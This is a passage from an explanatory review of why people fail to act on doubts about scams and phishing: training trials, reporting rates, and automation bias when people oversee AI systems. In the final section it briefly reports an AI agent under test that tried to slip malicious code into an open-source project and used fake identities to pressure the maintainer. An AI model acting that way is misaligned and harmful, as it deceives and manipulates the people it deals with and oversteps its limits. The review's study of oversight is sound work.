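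The researchers conclude that a single warning was no better than none, because suspicion did not differ significantly between those two groups. But the scores by stage suggest that the warning may have helped. It appeared only at the fourth stage, so it could not have raised suspicion in the first three. By the end of the call, the group that had received it scored 5.63, nearly as high as the group with constant AI alerts (5.73) and higher than the group without alerts (4.43). These averages are imprecise, since each group had only about 30 people.

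*SCRIPTMIND* is meant to turn suspicion into enough conviction for a person to end the call, but its reported results are ratings, and nobody had to hang up, pay or hand over an account number. The average increase of 1.3 points might be enough to make many people hang up, or it might come mostly from people who would have hung up anyway.

### How strong is the causal claim?

The claim that pressure defeats suspicion can mean that pressure keeps people from becoming suspicious, or that it stops suspicious people from acting on their doubts. Randomised experiments support a version of the first claim, finding that people given less time are slightly worse at recognising phishing. Evidence for the second is much thinner. Kircanski and colleagues found increased willingness to buy without increased belief, but in a selected group and with the cost set aside. The second claim is plausible, and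 victims' accounts often fit it, but no experiment described here has shown that pressure makes suspicious people less likely to act on their doubts.

Such an experiment is hard to design because pressure can change who is suspicious. Suppose 50 of 100 people suspect a calm request and 30 of them refuse it, so 60% of the suspicious people act on their doubts. An urgent version makes another 20 people mildly suspicious, but not enough to refuse. The same 30 people still refuse, but the rate falls to 43% because 70 people are now suspicious. That drop could be mistaken for evidence that urgency stopped people from acting on their doubts.

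Researchers could avoid this by recording suspicion first. They would show everyone the same odd request, ask how trustworthy several messages seemed, and only then give a random half of the suspicious participants a deadline. Participants would need some of their own money at stake and a phone number they could call to check. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the action rate from 60% to 45%, they would need about 170 suspicious people in each half, several times as many as Kircanski and colleagues had in any of their groups.

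People can take precautions without waiting for that result. Kircanski and colleagues recommend putting off financial decisions until the next day. A delay should help however pressure works, because it gives strong feelings time to fade and leaves time for a phone call. If the delay is a standing rule, the person also doesn't have to refuse anyone. But genuine emergencies have to wait too, so the rule suits company payments better than calls from a sister. It also doesn't help against a fraud that doesn't depend on haste. The Arup worker kept making payments even though he had several nights to reconsider.

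## How people explain a doubt away

People also drop or override doubts when nobody is hurrying them. Some may find an innocent explanation for what they noticed, or never think of fraud. Others stay doubtful but comply because questioning the request would be awkward, or because the possible reward seems worth the risk.

### Finding an innocent explanation

Even experts do not treat every oddity in an email as a sign of fraud. Wash (2020), in *How Experts Detect Phishing Scam Emails*, interviewed 21 IT experts about phishing emails they had caught in their own inboxes. They first tried to make sense of each email and relate it to the rest of their lives. As they did, they noticed things that seemed off, such as a bank putting account information in an email instead of in its secure messaging system. According to Route Fifty's *How to Identify Phishing Emails and Foil Attacks* (2021), these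 oddities only made them uncomfortable. They became suspicious when something else, usually a link, reminded them of phishing, and only then looked for technical details that would show whether the email was phishing.

If these experts had thought of an innocent explanation before they thought of phishing, it might have ended their discomfort. Phone calls and video meetings usually have no link to click, so people may not get the same reminder. Wash asked only about times the experts had caught phishing, so the interviews are not evidence of how often people settle on an innocent explanation.

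Distler (2023), in *The Influence of Context on Response to Spear-Phishing Attacks*, described one person who explained a doubt away. Fourteen employees of a European university worked at their desks under observation, without knowing that the study was about phishing. Each received a simulated phishing email that appeared to come from a professor they worked with and asked them to check whether they could log in to a website. Four clicked the link. One of the four was unsure which website the professor meant, but imagined that it might be one where staff had to create a profile, and clicked.

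People may also invent a likely sender. In *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024), one of 25 participants thought a text message "could be someone from my ward" (their church congregation) who wanted them to look at some plants. The same participant doubted a message from "James", because their boss was called James and would not have introduced himself that way. Knowing the boss well made the odd introduction harder to explain away.

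*Experiencing Deceptive AI* (Zhang, Xian and Schaub, 2025) found a similar pattern in interviews about deepfake fraud. Participants judged whether a message was authentic mainly by whether it suited the situation, and they often overlooked flaws in the picture or sound if the content "felt right". They were most vulnerable to fakes of people they knew moderately well, such as a former classmate or a coworker. One participant immediately recognised a fake of her sister because the mannerisms were wrong.

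An independent check does not protect people who disbelieve the answer. Another participant kept believing that a fake video call was real even after the friend it imitated said she had not been on it. The participant remembered the friend's familiar facial expressions and concluded, in the words of Zhang and colleagues' poster, "She is deceiving me!" The friendship ended.

These findings come from seven interviews with people selected from 336 who answered a screening survey, and the researchers did not technically verify their accounts. Seven accounts can show that people explain flaws away, but not how often they do so or whether imitations of moderately familiar people are the most dangerous.

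Knowing a subject well can make a fraudulent offer seem more plausible. *The psychology of scams* (Lea, Fischer and Evans, 2009), a study for the UK's Office of Fair Trading, a former consumer protection agency, found that victims often knew more than average about the subject of the scam. One victim recalled having no doubts, mainly because the scammers talked about alternative fuel, an industry the victim had worked in for years. Victims also reported putting more thought into scam offers than non-victims did, though the researchers caution that this may be because non-victims throw most such offers away at a glance.

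### Trusting by default

The other three university employees who clicked had no doubts to explain away. They described their reaction as automatic, and Distler saw them respond almost immediately. One happened to be waiting for an email about a new department website.

Truth-default theory, which the communication researcher Timothy Levine set out in *Truth-Default Theory (TDT)* (2014), would explain their behavior. It holds that people believe others, without considering that they might be deceived, unless something triggers suspicion. In *When to believe lies*, an essay for the website IAI, Levine argues that this default is useful because nobody could assess the truth of everything they hear.

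Possible triggers include an obvious motive to lie, suspicious behavior, a statement the listener knows to be false, and a warning from someone else. The theory gives more weight to what people say and the context than to their body language. It therefore predicts that a routine request from a familiar name will raise little suspicion, even if it contains flaws that a wary reader would spot.

The university experiment fits this prediction fairly well. Employees who did not click said the email was in the wrong language for that professor or addressed them by the wrong form of their name. Others had expected the professor to mention the website beforehand, or to talk to them in person when both were in the building. Most looked at the sender's address only after something else had made them suspicious.

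The adaptive lie detector account, a rival that *Lie–truth judgments* (Levine and Street, 2024) compares with truth-default theory, explains the same behavior without assuming that people believe by default. It holds that people weigh whatever evidence they have by how informative they think it is, and that they judge a message true in the same way as they judge it a lie. If 1 in 1,000 messages from a colleague's account is fake, and odd phrasing is 20 times as common in fakes as in genuine messages, an oddly phrased message has only about a 2% chance of being fake. Someone who reasoned this way would believe the message, as would someone who never considered fraud.

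Levine and Street acknowledge that the theories make many of the same predictions about behavior. Researchers could give people a trustworthy estimate of how common fraud is and see whether it made them more suspicious. But if it did, a supporter of truth-default theory could say that the estimate had acted as a trigger. The difference matters in practice because people who never think of fraud need a reminder, while people who have already considered how likely it is need better information.

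Trust by default mainly explains why people don't become suspicious, and is less useful for explaining why those who do then keep quiet or comply.

### The cost of questioning someone

Of the ten university employees who didn't click, seven reported the email to the IT department. The other three protected themselves, but a suspicious employee who tells nobody leaves colleagues exposed to the same attack.

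Some participants worried about not answering a genuine email. Some did not report phishing because they feared getting someone into trouble over a message that was merely unprofessional, did not know how to report it, or expected reporting to make more work for them. The review *MORPHEUS* (2025) also identifies not knowing how to report an email as a possible barrier.

Embarrassment can also keep people quiet after they learn that an email was fake. The four who clicked landed on an anti-phishing training page, and none told anyone. One considered using the phishing-report button, but thought this "would look a bit guilty" after clicking. Their silence would be more worrying after a real attack, since the IT department gains little from a report of its own exercise. But some may not have realized at first that it was an exercise, because nearly all of them closed the page without reading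 it, and the one who considered the button initially feared a data breach.

Colleagues also made it easier for people to act. One participant called out to the professor, "come have a look! You are sending spam!" Another asked officemates whether they had received the email, then reported it and got a round of applause. In *Knowledge and Capabilities that Non-Expert Users Bring to Phishing Detection*, Wash, Nthala and Rader (2021) surveyed 297 Americans without technical expertise about a suspicious email they remembered. The researchers count asking other people for advice and checking with the sender among the strengths of ordinary users.

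None of the four who clicked reported suspecting the email and clicking anyway to avoid offending the professor. A stronger test would compare suspicious employees who could check a request without their boss finding out with others whose boss would know they had checked. If the first group checked more often, the difference would measure how much the fear of giving offence matters.

*An Analysis of the Impact of Psychological Factors and Techniques* reports a laboratory experiment in which requests that invoked authority succeeded only 13.3% of the time, although earlier studies had found authority persuasive. The most common objection among participants who refused was that the request had come through an inappropriate channel. The researchers suggest that their messages were unconvincing, and participants risked nothing by refusing an imaginary boss.

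Fear of giving offence poorly explains why people reply to a letter from a stranger who promises a prize, because they could throw the letter away without upsetting anyone they know.

### A knowing gamble

Some victims of prize scams realised that something was wrong and replied anyway. The Office of Fair Trading study describes them as taking a "long-odds gamble", trying "on the off-chance that it might be genuine" because the possible prize was so large. One sent £12 in the hope of receiving about £5,800, despite saying "I know this is not going to happen".

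If £12 was all this person could lose, the bet made sense at any chance of winning above about 0.2%, or one in 480. But they were probably risking more than £12, because scammers put people who respond on a "suckers list" and approach them again. If replying to a scam led to another £300 in losses on average, the chance of a genuine prize would have to be about 5% for the bet to make sense. Someone who considers only the amount in the letter can therefore calculate sensibly and still take a bad bet.

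The evidence that people gamble knowingly comes mainly from interviews with 25 people who had lost money. They had identified themselves as victims, most had presumably told their story before, and each received £50 for taking part. The study does not report how many of them gambled knowingly. Its summary says that "some people" saw their response as a gamble, but also that victims are "often acting against their own better judgement". The interviews are better evidence that some victims do this than that victims often do.

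Even the quotation about the £12 is ambiguous. What appears to be the same sentence also serves as an example of throwing good money after bad, because the speaker began by saying that earlier payments were already lost. We can't tell whether this person would have sent £12 to a scammer they had never paid. Another victim, describing the time between two payments, said "I wanted it to be real" but also knew "there may be something false about it". This is a clearer account of paying despite a doubt, although this victim, too, was speaking after the loss.

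Some victims hid their decision from relatives. One did not tell her husband because he "would probably have said 'Don't be such a damn fool'". The researchers suggest that these victims half knew they were being unwise and feared hearing someone else confirm it. But people also hide legal bets and expensive purchases from their spouses, so secrecy is only weak evidence that a victim suspected a scam.

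The researchers recommend telling the public that "your gut instinct is almost invariably right" when you think an offer might be a scam. Interviews with people who lost money to scams cannot show this, because they leave out people who wrongly suspected a genuine offer. The advice is probably sound for unexpected prize letters, most of which are scams. It would be wrong for judging whether a voice is real, because people suspect real voices nearly as often as good clones.

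Later research has added little direct evidence that people gamble knowingly. In one of 18 interviews in *Mental States*, a victim preferred "making a little money over doing nothing", which shows a motive but not that the victim had doubts. *Compliance with mass marketing solicitation* tried to change how people processed a prize letter, but this did not alter their stated willingness to respond. The study had no untreated comparison group and did not observe whether anyone would really have called.

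A gamble also needs a prize. The Arup worker had nothing obvious to gain by sending away his employer's money.

### Accepting a flawed profile

An older experiment with fake social network profiles includes examples of all these reasons. In *DeepPhish* (Mink, Luo and colleagues, 2022), 286 people played a project manager whose company had just merged with another. Each saw three LinkedIn profiles of supposed new colleagues and decided whether to accept their connection requests. One profile used a real photo and text based on real résumés. The others each contained a flaw, such as a distorted face, a repetitive biography or a job history that contradicted the biography. The researchers made the flawed photos and text with StyleGAN2 and GPT-2, both now long out of date.

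Participants who received no warning about AI-generated profiles accepted 90% of the consistent profiles and 79% to 85% of the flawed ones, depending on the flaw. After a warning or training, acceptance of the three most noticeable kinds of flawed profile fell to between 43% and 71%.

Across all groups, participants mentioned the distorted photos in 21% of their explanations and the faulty biographies in 13%. Without a warning, they rejected between 15% and 21% of the flawed profiles. These rates don't show how many people saw a flaw and accepted the profile anyway, because everyone who noticed a flaw could have rejected the profile. But the researchers thought that flawed photos had little effect on the decisions of unwarned participants. One of these participants wrote that a profile "looks excellent" but wondered what was going on with the photo.

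Even after training, participants often attributed flaws in text to poor human writing. This was reasonable, because many real people write repetitive biographies. Distorted faces have fewer innocent explanations, and participants who had received a warning often recognised them as AI-generated.

Ten participants explained why they were inclined to accept requests. One saw "nothing to lose", while others felt obliged to accept a colleague or thought declining a senior person would be "bad form". The risk falls mostly on the employer. Accepting a request may well do the employee no harm, but the researchers point out that an attacker can use several such connections to work towards a company's chief executive.

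Later research has paid more attention to the opposite mistake, classifying real profiles as deepfakes. For *It's Trying Too Hard to Look Real*, Mink, Wei and colleagues recruited 695 people to study when human moderators make this mistake and whether it affects some groups more than others. There were already examples in the earlier experiment, where participants who had received a warning took a glint on a real woman's tooth for an AI error, and two thought that the names Chris and Alex did not suit a Black woman.

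People can also interpret the same feature of a message in opposite ways. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), which used newer language models, participants explained what made AI-written phishing emails more or less convincing. Among comments that took a clear view of urgency or pressure, 52.4% were positive and 47.6% were negative. One participant said that a $100 gift card made an email seem more legitimate, but also that a reward seemed "a bit too promotional" for a real company survey. Better writing removes the old flaws, but readers still have to decide how to interpret an unusual offer.

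### Matching the remedy to the reason

People who explain a doubt away or never have one hold a mistaken belief and have no suspicion to act on. They need either something that makes them think of fraud while they are deciding, as a link did for Wash's experts, or a check that happens whether or not they are suspicious.

Someone making a reasonable bet already knows that the request may be fraudulent, so another reminder adds little. A more accurate idea of the odds, or of everything they could lose, might change their decision. The Office of Fair Trading study recommends asking "How much could I lose here?" instead of thinking about the prize. But an employee who accepts every connection request has no reason to stop unless the employer makes its own risk part of the employee's decision, for example with a rule about whom to accept.

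People may know the risk and want to check, but fear how others will react. A manager could remove much of that fear by asking staff to call back about every unusual payment, so that they don't seem to be accusing anyone of fraud when they call. A private way to report doubts would help people who worry about getting a colleague into trouble.

Offering a free, private check could help researchers tell these groups apart. People who fear giving offence should use it much more than a check that the requester would hear about. People who believe the request is genuine would mostly ignore both. Gamblers should also welcome a free check, since it could keep them from losing their money, but the victims who hid their plans from their families might refuse it because they did not want to know the answer. An optional check would not protect these victims, but a bank might if it held the payment until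 someone had verified it.

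## What phishing training changes and what it does not

In three field trials, each with more than 12,000 employees, phishing training changed how often people clicked by less than two percentage points, and not always for the better. Many employers offer this training on the assumption that people who know the signs of phishing will become suspicious and act on their suspicion.

The usual methods of phishing training are annual courses, simulated phishing and embedded lessons. An annual course typically consists of videos and a quiz about computer security. In simulated phishing, an employer sends its staff harmless imitations of phishing emails and records who clicks. Anyone who clicks usually lands on an embedded lesson, a page that explains that the email was a test and lists the signs they missed. The theory is that people learn best right after a mistake.

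### The UC San Diego Health trial

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports an eight-month experiment at UC San Diego Health. In each active month of 2023, 19,789 employees received one of ten simulated phishing emails. The organisation had randomly assigned them to five groups. In four groups, people who clicked saw a lesson, while in the fifth they saw only an error page. Each lesson was either a page to read or a set of questions, and it used either a stock example or the email that had just fooled the person.

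On average across the ten emails, 13.8% of the untrained group and 12.0% of the trained groups clicked, a difference of 1.7 points before rounding. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that training reduced the odds of clicking by 9.5%, a larger reduction than chance would be likely to produce. The four kinds of lesson did about equally well, with average click rates between 11.9% and 12.2%.

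The choice of email affected clicks far more than training did. In a message about a suspended Outlook account, 1.8% of recipients clicked the link, compared with 30.8% in one about vacation policy. A company that sent the vacation email in January and the Outlook email in June would see clicks fall by 94% even if nobody had learned anything.

The benefit was small partly because few employees saw a lesson at any one time. In the first month, 9.7% of employees clicked, and the rest got no training. By the eighth month, 56% had clicked at least once. If that share rose steadily, about 30% of employees had already clicked before a typical later email. If the whole 1.7-point benefit came from those employees, lessons lowered their click rate by nearly 6 points. This rough estimate suggests that a lesson may help the people who see it more than the overall figure implies.

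Most people who saw a lesson paid it little attention. More than half of the visits ended within 10 seconds. Depending on the lesson, 37% to 51% of visits registered no time at all, though software that blocks tracking may explain some of these. People completed 24% of the lessons. They were no less likely to finish a repeat lesson than a first one, so boredom with repeated training probably doesn't explain the low attention.

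People who completed a question-and-answer lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later phishing email than people who saw one without finishing it. But they had chosen to finish, and may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues argue against this explanation because people who finished a reading page did no better than those who left it unfinished. However, finishing the question-and-answer lesson meant answering every question, while finishing the reading page only meant pressing a button at the bottom, so finishing the lesson may have been a better sign that someone was already careful.

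Employees who had completed the annual course in the past month clicked on phishing links about as often as those who were overdue to repeat it. The comparison was not randomised, and it could not have detected a benefit that lasted for years, because nearly everyone had presumably taken the course at some point. Earlier research makes such a benefit unlikely, since scores on security quizzes tend to return to their old level within months.

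### Other large trials found no benefit

In an earlier trial, employees with access to lessons clicked on phishing emails more often than those without. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2022) describes 15 months of testing at a large company with logistics, finance, transport and IT businesses. Each of 14,733 employees received eight simulated phishing emails. A random half saw a lesson page if they fell for one, but did not have to read it. That half clicked 3,593 times, against 3,087 for the other half, and went on to do something dangerous, such as entering a password, 2,730 times against 2,155. In the lesson group, 801 people clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the other group.

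The lesson page may have given people a false sense of security. Among questionnaire respondents who remembered it, 43% said seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought the page had rescued them from a real attack. They might then have needed more evidence of phishing before holding back from the next email, even if they were just as good at spotting it. The researchers offer this only as a possible explanation, and just 151 people completed the questionnaire.

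*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) tested training given before a simulated phishing email, so it was not limited to people who clicked. At an American financial technology firm, 6,023 employees watched videos and took a quiz, 6,026 did the same and then practised on sample emails, and 462 had no training until after the study. Each then received one simulated phishing email within three months. Neither kind of training significantly changed how many people clicked or reported the email.

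| Trial | Clicked without training | Clicked with training |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 13.8% | 12.0% |
| Lain and colleagues | 5.2% | 6.1% |
| Rozema and Davis | 9.8% | 10.5% |

The result at the technology firm is less decisive than the paper's title suggests because the untrained group was small. The margin of error on the 0.7-point difference is nearly 3 points either way, so a 2-point reduction in clicks from training, slightly more than at UC San Diego Health, could have gone undetected.

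Training may also have worked better on hard emails than on easy ones. The firm's security staff used a scale from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to rate each email by how many visible flaws it had and how well it fitted the recipients' work. People clicked on 7.0% of the easy emails and 15.0% of the hard ones. Training's effect was over 9 points more favorable on hard emails than on easy ones. Rozema and Davis call the overall pattern non-significant, but they report a p-value of .014, which would normally count as significant. If the firm distributed the emails evenly, only about 170 untrained people would have received a hard one, so the pattern needs confirming.

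Falling for a phishing test may itself make a person slightly more likely to fall for the next one. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed 17 test campaigns sent to 19,341 university employees between 2016 and 2020. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for people who had not. Most of that gap arises because some people are consistently more likely to click. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimate that a click and the lesson that followed raised the chance of another click by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points.

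The increase nearly disappeared after lessons that discussed emotions or mental shortcuts and urged people to report phishing. But everyone who clicked was sent to a lesson, so the study cannot separate the effect of the lesson from the effect of the click. It also compared only 17 lessons, one per campaign.

### Why other studies find larger benefits

Pooled results look much better for training. *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024) combined 69 studies and found an average benefit of 0.75 standard deviations. The benefit was 1.02 standard deviations for attitudes, knowledge and other predictors of behavior, but 0.36 for behavior itself.

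The estimate for behavior is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.80. The studies are consistent with no benefit or with one as large as the overall average. On the same scale, the reduction at UC San Diego Health is only about 0.055 standard deviations.

Conditions in laboratory studies are more favorable to training than those in field trials. Participants have agreed to spend time on training, and in one study that Ho and colleagues cite they spent 15 minutes on it, whereas most hospital employees closed the page within seconds. Researchers often test people soon after the lesson, before they forget it. Participants also know they are there to judge emails, while employees have other work to do, and busy people are worse at spotting suspicious messages. A laboratory test can therefore show that people can learn from a lesson, even if few employees would learn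 from it at work.

Making the lesson compulsory might get people to pay attention to it. Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (*Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, 2025) followed more than 1,300 employees at 20 companies under one owner. Anyone who fell for a simulated email had to complete a short course before resuming normal work. The share of simulated emails that fooled their recipients fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last three months of the year.

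The companies had no untrained group for comparison, and the emails changed from month to month. Some fooled nobody, while one that imitated a notification from a project-management tool succeeded 36% of the time. The fall might therefore reflect less convincing emails as well as better judgment. Staff turnover also affected the results, since new employees made up less than 10% of the workforce during hiring periods but accounted for about a quarter of the failures.

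Tóth and colleagues also report that employees who failed a test and took the course were 70% less likely to fail again. But the figure behind this claim is that about 70% of people who failed once did not fail a second time, which is not the same as a 70% reduction. Suppose nobody learns anything and everyone has a 5.1% chance of falling for each of ten emails, which was the average failure rate in the study. Then 78% of those who fail at all will fail only once. A 70% share is therefore no evidence that the course worked. (Nor does it show that the course failed, because some people are more easily fooled than others and would be expected to fail repeatedly.)

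According to Ho and colleagues, the controlled company study *Content, Nudges and Incentives* also found that training helped only a little, and no more than emails that only warned of consequences for failing another test. Making the training mandatory or rewarding people did not make it more effective. The benefit may therefore come mainly from reminding people that phishing exists.

### AI-written phishing after a training briefing

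AI has made it cheap to write a different phishing email for every employee. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) studied phishing among 7,741 university staff. A week before the phishing began, all of them received a briefing that linked to training material and advised them to delete suspicious emails. For 3,310 of them, language models built a profile from a web search for the person's email address and then wrote an email based on it, for about $0.03 per person.

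About 10% of the people targeted this way clicked, compared with 3.7% of those sent a generic email written by AI and 4.1% of those sent a generic one written by a person. A researcher with experience of phishing wrote 100 personalised emails by hand, spending about seven minutes on each, and 24 people clicked.

Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate, but much of that difference comes from who received the emails. Only people with information about them online could be sent personalised emails, while most of the generic emails went to people without any, who clicked less. Of the 600 people who had information online but were sent generic emails, about 6% clicked on average, with rates from 3.3% to 7.6% depending on the email and the amount of information. Among comparable people, personalisation therefore made clicking about 1.7 times as likely.

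The attack was least effective against people with the most personal information online. Their click rate was 6.3%, compared with over 12% for people with little or moderate information. Emails based on long profiles tended to stray from the facts about the person, and people with large public profiles may also be more wary.

A smaller experiment found much higher click rates. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), 54% of people clicked on automated personalised emails, compared with 12% for a control email. But the 101 participants were split into four groups, so each percentage is based on about 25 people.

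Every group in the university experiment received a briefing, so the experiment cannot show whether the briefing helped. It does show that many people remain vulnerable to emails that fit their work, even after a briefing. Awareness campaigns that use only generic emails would underestimate this risk.

### Clicks do not reveal doubts

None of these trials measured whether people were suspicious when they clicked, so the weak results could mean that people didn't notice the phishing or that they had doubts and clicked anyway.

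An unclicked email is just as ambiguous. At the university that Hydari and colleagues studied, recipients opened only about 35% of the simulated phishing emails in campaigns that tracked opens. Tracking can miss opens, but many of the people who did not click probably never read the message.

Knowing about phishing is different from suspecting a particular email. Someone can get every quiz question right and still not think of phishing when a message about vacation policy arrives. The experts whom Wash interviewed also needed something to remind them of phishing before they became suspicious. So the pooled finding that training improves knowledge more than behavior does not necessarily mean that people click on emails they suspect.

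Warnings on emails better indicate what stops people. Lain and colleagues randomly divided the company's employees into three groups. One saw a short notice above each simulated email saying it looked suspicious, another saw a notice that also listed reasons, and the third saw no warning.

| Notice above the email | Clicks | Approximate click rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,964 | 10.1% |
| Short | 1,427 | 3.6% |
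| Detailed | 1,289 | 3.3% |

Both notices prevented about two-thirds of the clicks, and the list of reasons did not add a significant benefit. This suggests that most people who clicked without a warning had little or no suspicion, and that they would have held back if they had been suspicious. If most of them had already been suspicious and clicked anyway, a warning should have made less difference. The result also means that fewer than 4% of recipients per email could have read a warning and clicked anyway.

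One weakness of this inference is that an official warning gives employees an excuse to ignore an email as well as information about it. An employee who privately doubts an email but fears ignoring a real request can point to the warning if anyone complains. The warning may therefore have prevented some clicks by giving employees the permission they needed to act on doubts they already had.

The warnings were also unusually reliable. The company put them on simulated phishing but not on genuine emails that its filter classified as suspicious, so employees could learn that a warning always meant phishing. Ordinary filters mistakenly flag some genuine emails. If a filter flagged nine genuine emails for every phishing email, people who ignored its warnings would be right nine times out of ten, and many might stop reading the warnings.

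The same experiment could also show whether lessons help people act on a suspicion, because the company assigned lessons and warnings independently and some employees received both. If lessons help in this way, they should have reduced clicking even among employees who had just read a warning that the email was suspicious. The published analysis treats lessons and warnings separately and does not test this.

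The trials also don't cover the kind of fraud that hit Arup. Lain and colleagues planned to include a simulated request from the chief executive, but the company cancelled it because it caused confusion. Most of the tests asked people to click a link about a routine matter, which they could ignore without offending anyone. People may find it much harder to act on a doubt about a direct order to pay.

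### When one suspicious person can protect the rest

Employees who don't fall for a phishing email protect themselves, but an attacker who writes to 50 people may need only one of them to click. If someone reports the email early, the security team may be able to block the link or warn everyone else, so the company needs only a few people to report their suspicions.

The company that Lain and colleagues studied had added a reporting button to its email program. On average, employees clicked on 5.7% of the simulated emails and reported 9.4%. If 50 people received the same email and decided independently, then

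P(nobody clicks) = (1 − 0.057)^50 ≈ 5%

P(someone reports it) = 1 − (1 − 0.094)^50 ≈ 99%

Even if fewer than one in ten employees reports a phishing email, someone in the workforce would therefore almost always raise an alarm, though someone would almost always click too.

Reports also have to arrive quickly. About 10% came within five minutes of the email, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that an attack on 100 employees would produce 8 to 25 reports, with a high probability that at least one would arrive within five minutes. If each report has a 10% chance of arriving that fast, that probability is 93% with 25 reports but only 57% with 8. The probability of at least one report within half an hour is at least 94% in both cases.

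Rozema and Davis measured whether anyone reported a simulated phishing email before the first person clicked on it. Of the 17 emails that people both clicked on and reported, nine were reported before the first click. Half of all reports arrived within 21 minutes. This is a demanding test, because a report that comes after the first click can still protect everyone who has yet to open the email. Training had no clear effect on whether the first report came before the first click, but 17 emails are too few to rule out an effect.

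Employees' reports of suspicious emails can be useful even when some are wrong. In the study by Lain and colleagues, about 68% of the emails employees reported were malicious or simulated phishing, or 79% if spam counts as a correct report. Software sorted the reports first, so the IT department had to judge only about 1.5 emails a day for more than 21,000 employees. In the last five months of the study, the reports exposed 252 real phishing campaigns, totaling 28,830 emails. Each false alarm took little work to handle, so employees could report an email even when their doubt was too mild to justify ignoring its request.

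Employees also kept reporting suspicious emails throughout the 15 months. Those who were told that they had correctly identified a malicious email went on to report more than others. However, the feedback group included only people who had already reported a malicious email, while the comparison group included people who had only ever reported legitimate ones. Some of the difference may therefore reflect who was already better at spotting phishing.

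Reporting a phishing email can limit the damage even after someone has made a mistake. Of the employees who had no lessons and did something dangerous, 6% immediately reported the email. They became suspicious too late to protect their own passwords, but their reports could still warn others.

Click rates are an incomplete measure of training, because a lesson that prevented no clicks could still be useful if it led more people to report phishing emails. Ho and colleagues did not study reporting, and Rozema and Davis found reporting rates of 9.7% with training and 8.9% without, a difference that could easily be chance. More reporting would help most against small attacks. If five people receive an email, a 9.4% reporting rate gives only a 39% chance that at least one of them reports it, and doubling the rate would raise that to about 65%.

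Personalised phishing could make one employee's report less useful for warning others, because no two people receive the same message. A report may still help if the emails share a web domain, as they might when attackers reuse domains to save effort. Personalisation may also make people less likely to report. In *Engineered Persuasion*, 180 American workers said what they would do with AI-written phishing emails that contained increasing amounts of detail about their jobs and colleagues. As the detail increased, those who would not click became less likely to choose reporting and more likely to choose deleting. Participants could pick only one response, and their choices were hypothetical. If employees behave the same way, personalised emails would lead more of them to protect themselves without warning anyone. Some already keep quiet because they fear causing trouble or do not know how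 to report.

When a fraud targets a single employee, no colleagues can raise the alarm, but reporting can still help because it gives the decision to someone the fraudster is not talking to. If the Arup worker had forwarded the first email to a security team while he still doubted it, people who never joined the video call could have checked the request.

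## What happens when people oversee AI systems

Reviewers who let a machine's mistake through usually did not recognise it. Two experiments traced in detail how people came to accept faulty results, and the person had clearly recognised the fault in only 5 of the 54 failures. Fraud research therefore applies best to AI oversight where it explains why people miss things. It is much less clear whether reviewers also approve work they privately doubt.

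Reviewers face a high volume of work, deadlines and a system with a record of success, though seldom a caller who pleads or threatens. An AI agent carries out a task through a series of its own actions, and a programmer supervising one may approve dozens of them in an afternoon. Nearly all are harmless, so approving one unread saves time and rarely causes a problem.

Occasionally an AI system does pressure people. In July 2026, an agent being tested at the UK AI Security Institute tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake online identities to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer caught the code and refused, according to a statement from the institute quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons.

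### Looking without seeing

Automation bias is when people follow a machine's output instead of checking for themselves, even when available evidence contradicts it. They may never look at the evidence, or may look without taking it in, and in both cases they have no doubts to act on. Others may understand the evidence and have doubts, but follow the machine anyway.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) had engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid diagnosed the fault. Students could compare the diagnosis with readings such as tank levels and gas flows, but they had to click on each reading to see it, so the researchers knew which ones the students had checked.

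In the first experiment, 18 students followed the aid when it gave a wrong diagnosis. Seven of them had skipped some of the readings they needed, but the other 11 had opened them all. Students who caught the error spent much longer than usual on readings that did not fit the diagnosis. Those who missed it spent no extra time on them, which suggests that they had not taken in the numbers.

The researchers tested this more directly in the second experiment, with 88 students. They stopped the simulation right after each student's decision and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students had followed a wrong diagnosis, six of them without opening every necessary reading. Another four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the diagnosis, but the flow had been much lower. Only one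 of the eleven could report the contradiction, and he gave no clear reason for following the aid anyway.

These answers allow a rough estimate of how often the students acted on their suspicion. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, 73 could recall all the readings they had checked. One other student understood the contradiction but complied, so 73 of the 74 who knew what the readings showed (99%) acted. The conditions were unusually favorable, though, because the readings plainly contradicted the diagnosis, the students had learned how to check it, and rejecting it offended nobody. Vague unease about plausible work is harder to act on.

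A longer record of success did not make students more likely to follow the wrong diagnosis. After five correct diagnoses, 6 of 44 students followed it, compared with 5 of 44 after twenty. Whether they had ever seen the aid fail mattered more. Of the students who had, 2 of 44 followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of 44 who had not. But the effect of seeing a failure may have faded. Among students who had most recently seen 20 correct diagnoses, 2 of 22 who had seen the aid fail followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 3 of 22 who had not, although these numbers are too small to be conclusive.

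A later study, *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids: The impact of time pressure*, found that time pressure made decisions worse, and that an aid reduced the damage only if its advice came after the person's own assessment. People working with the aid mostly did worse than the aid alone. They must sometimes have overruled correct advice, since always following the aid would have matched its performance. Encouraging reviewers to distrust a machine can therefore also do harm.

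### Why passing tests did not expose faulty code

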